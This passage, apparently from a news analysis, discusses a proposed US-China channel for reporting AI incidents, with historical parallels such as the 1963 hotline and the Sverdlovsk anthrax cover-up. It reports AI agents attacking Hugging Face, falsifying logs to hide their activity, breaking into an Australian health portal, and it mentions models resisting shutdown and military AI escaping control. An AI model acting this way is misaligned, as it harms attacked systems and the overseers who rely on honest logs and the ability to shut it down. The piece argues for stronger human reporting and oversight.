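The first duty would be worth having. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing could do the same with an AI channel during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. But a missed call is easy to detect, and the governments could practise with test calls, as Washington and Moscow do on the hotline they set up in 1963.

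The last duty matters most for human survival, because a model resisting shutdown in a laboratory is a warning that comes before anyone is hurt. It is also the hardest to enforce. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret weapons plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and it kept to that story for more than a decade because the truth would have exposed its breach of the convention. Any government, Washington as much as Beijing, would have a similar reason to lie if its secret military AI escaped control.

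Honest governments can also fail to report an incident, because they may not know what happened. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Until then, OpenAI could not have told the American government that an American system was behind the attack.

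Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government health portals. Under a channel between only the US and China, neither government would have to notify Australia. The agreement could be extended to cover any affected country without adding doctrine, although Washington and Beijing might not want to share sensitive details so widely. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two governments protected such information.

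He also said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours. The United States had no general federal rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents when the agents attacked Hugging Face. California's law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is soon enough for a regulator who wants to learn from mistakes, but too late for an official who has to explain to Beijing that night why an American agent is inside a Chinese power grid. Congress could set a shorter national deadline without negotiating with China.
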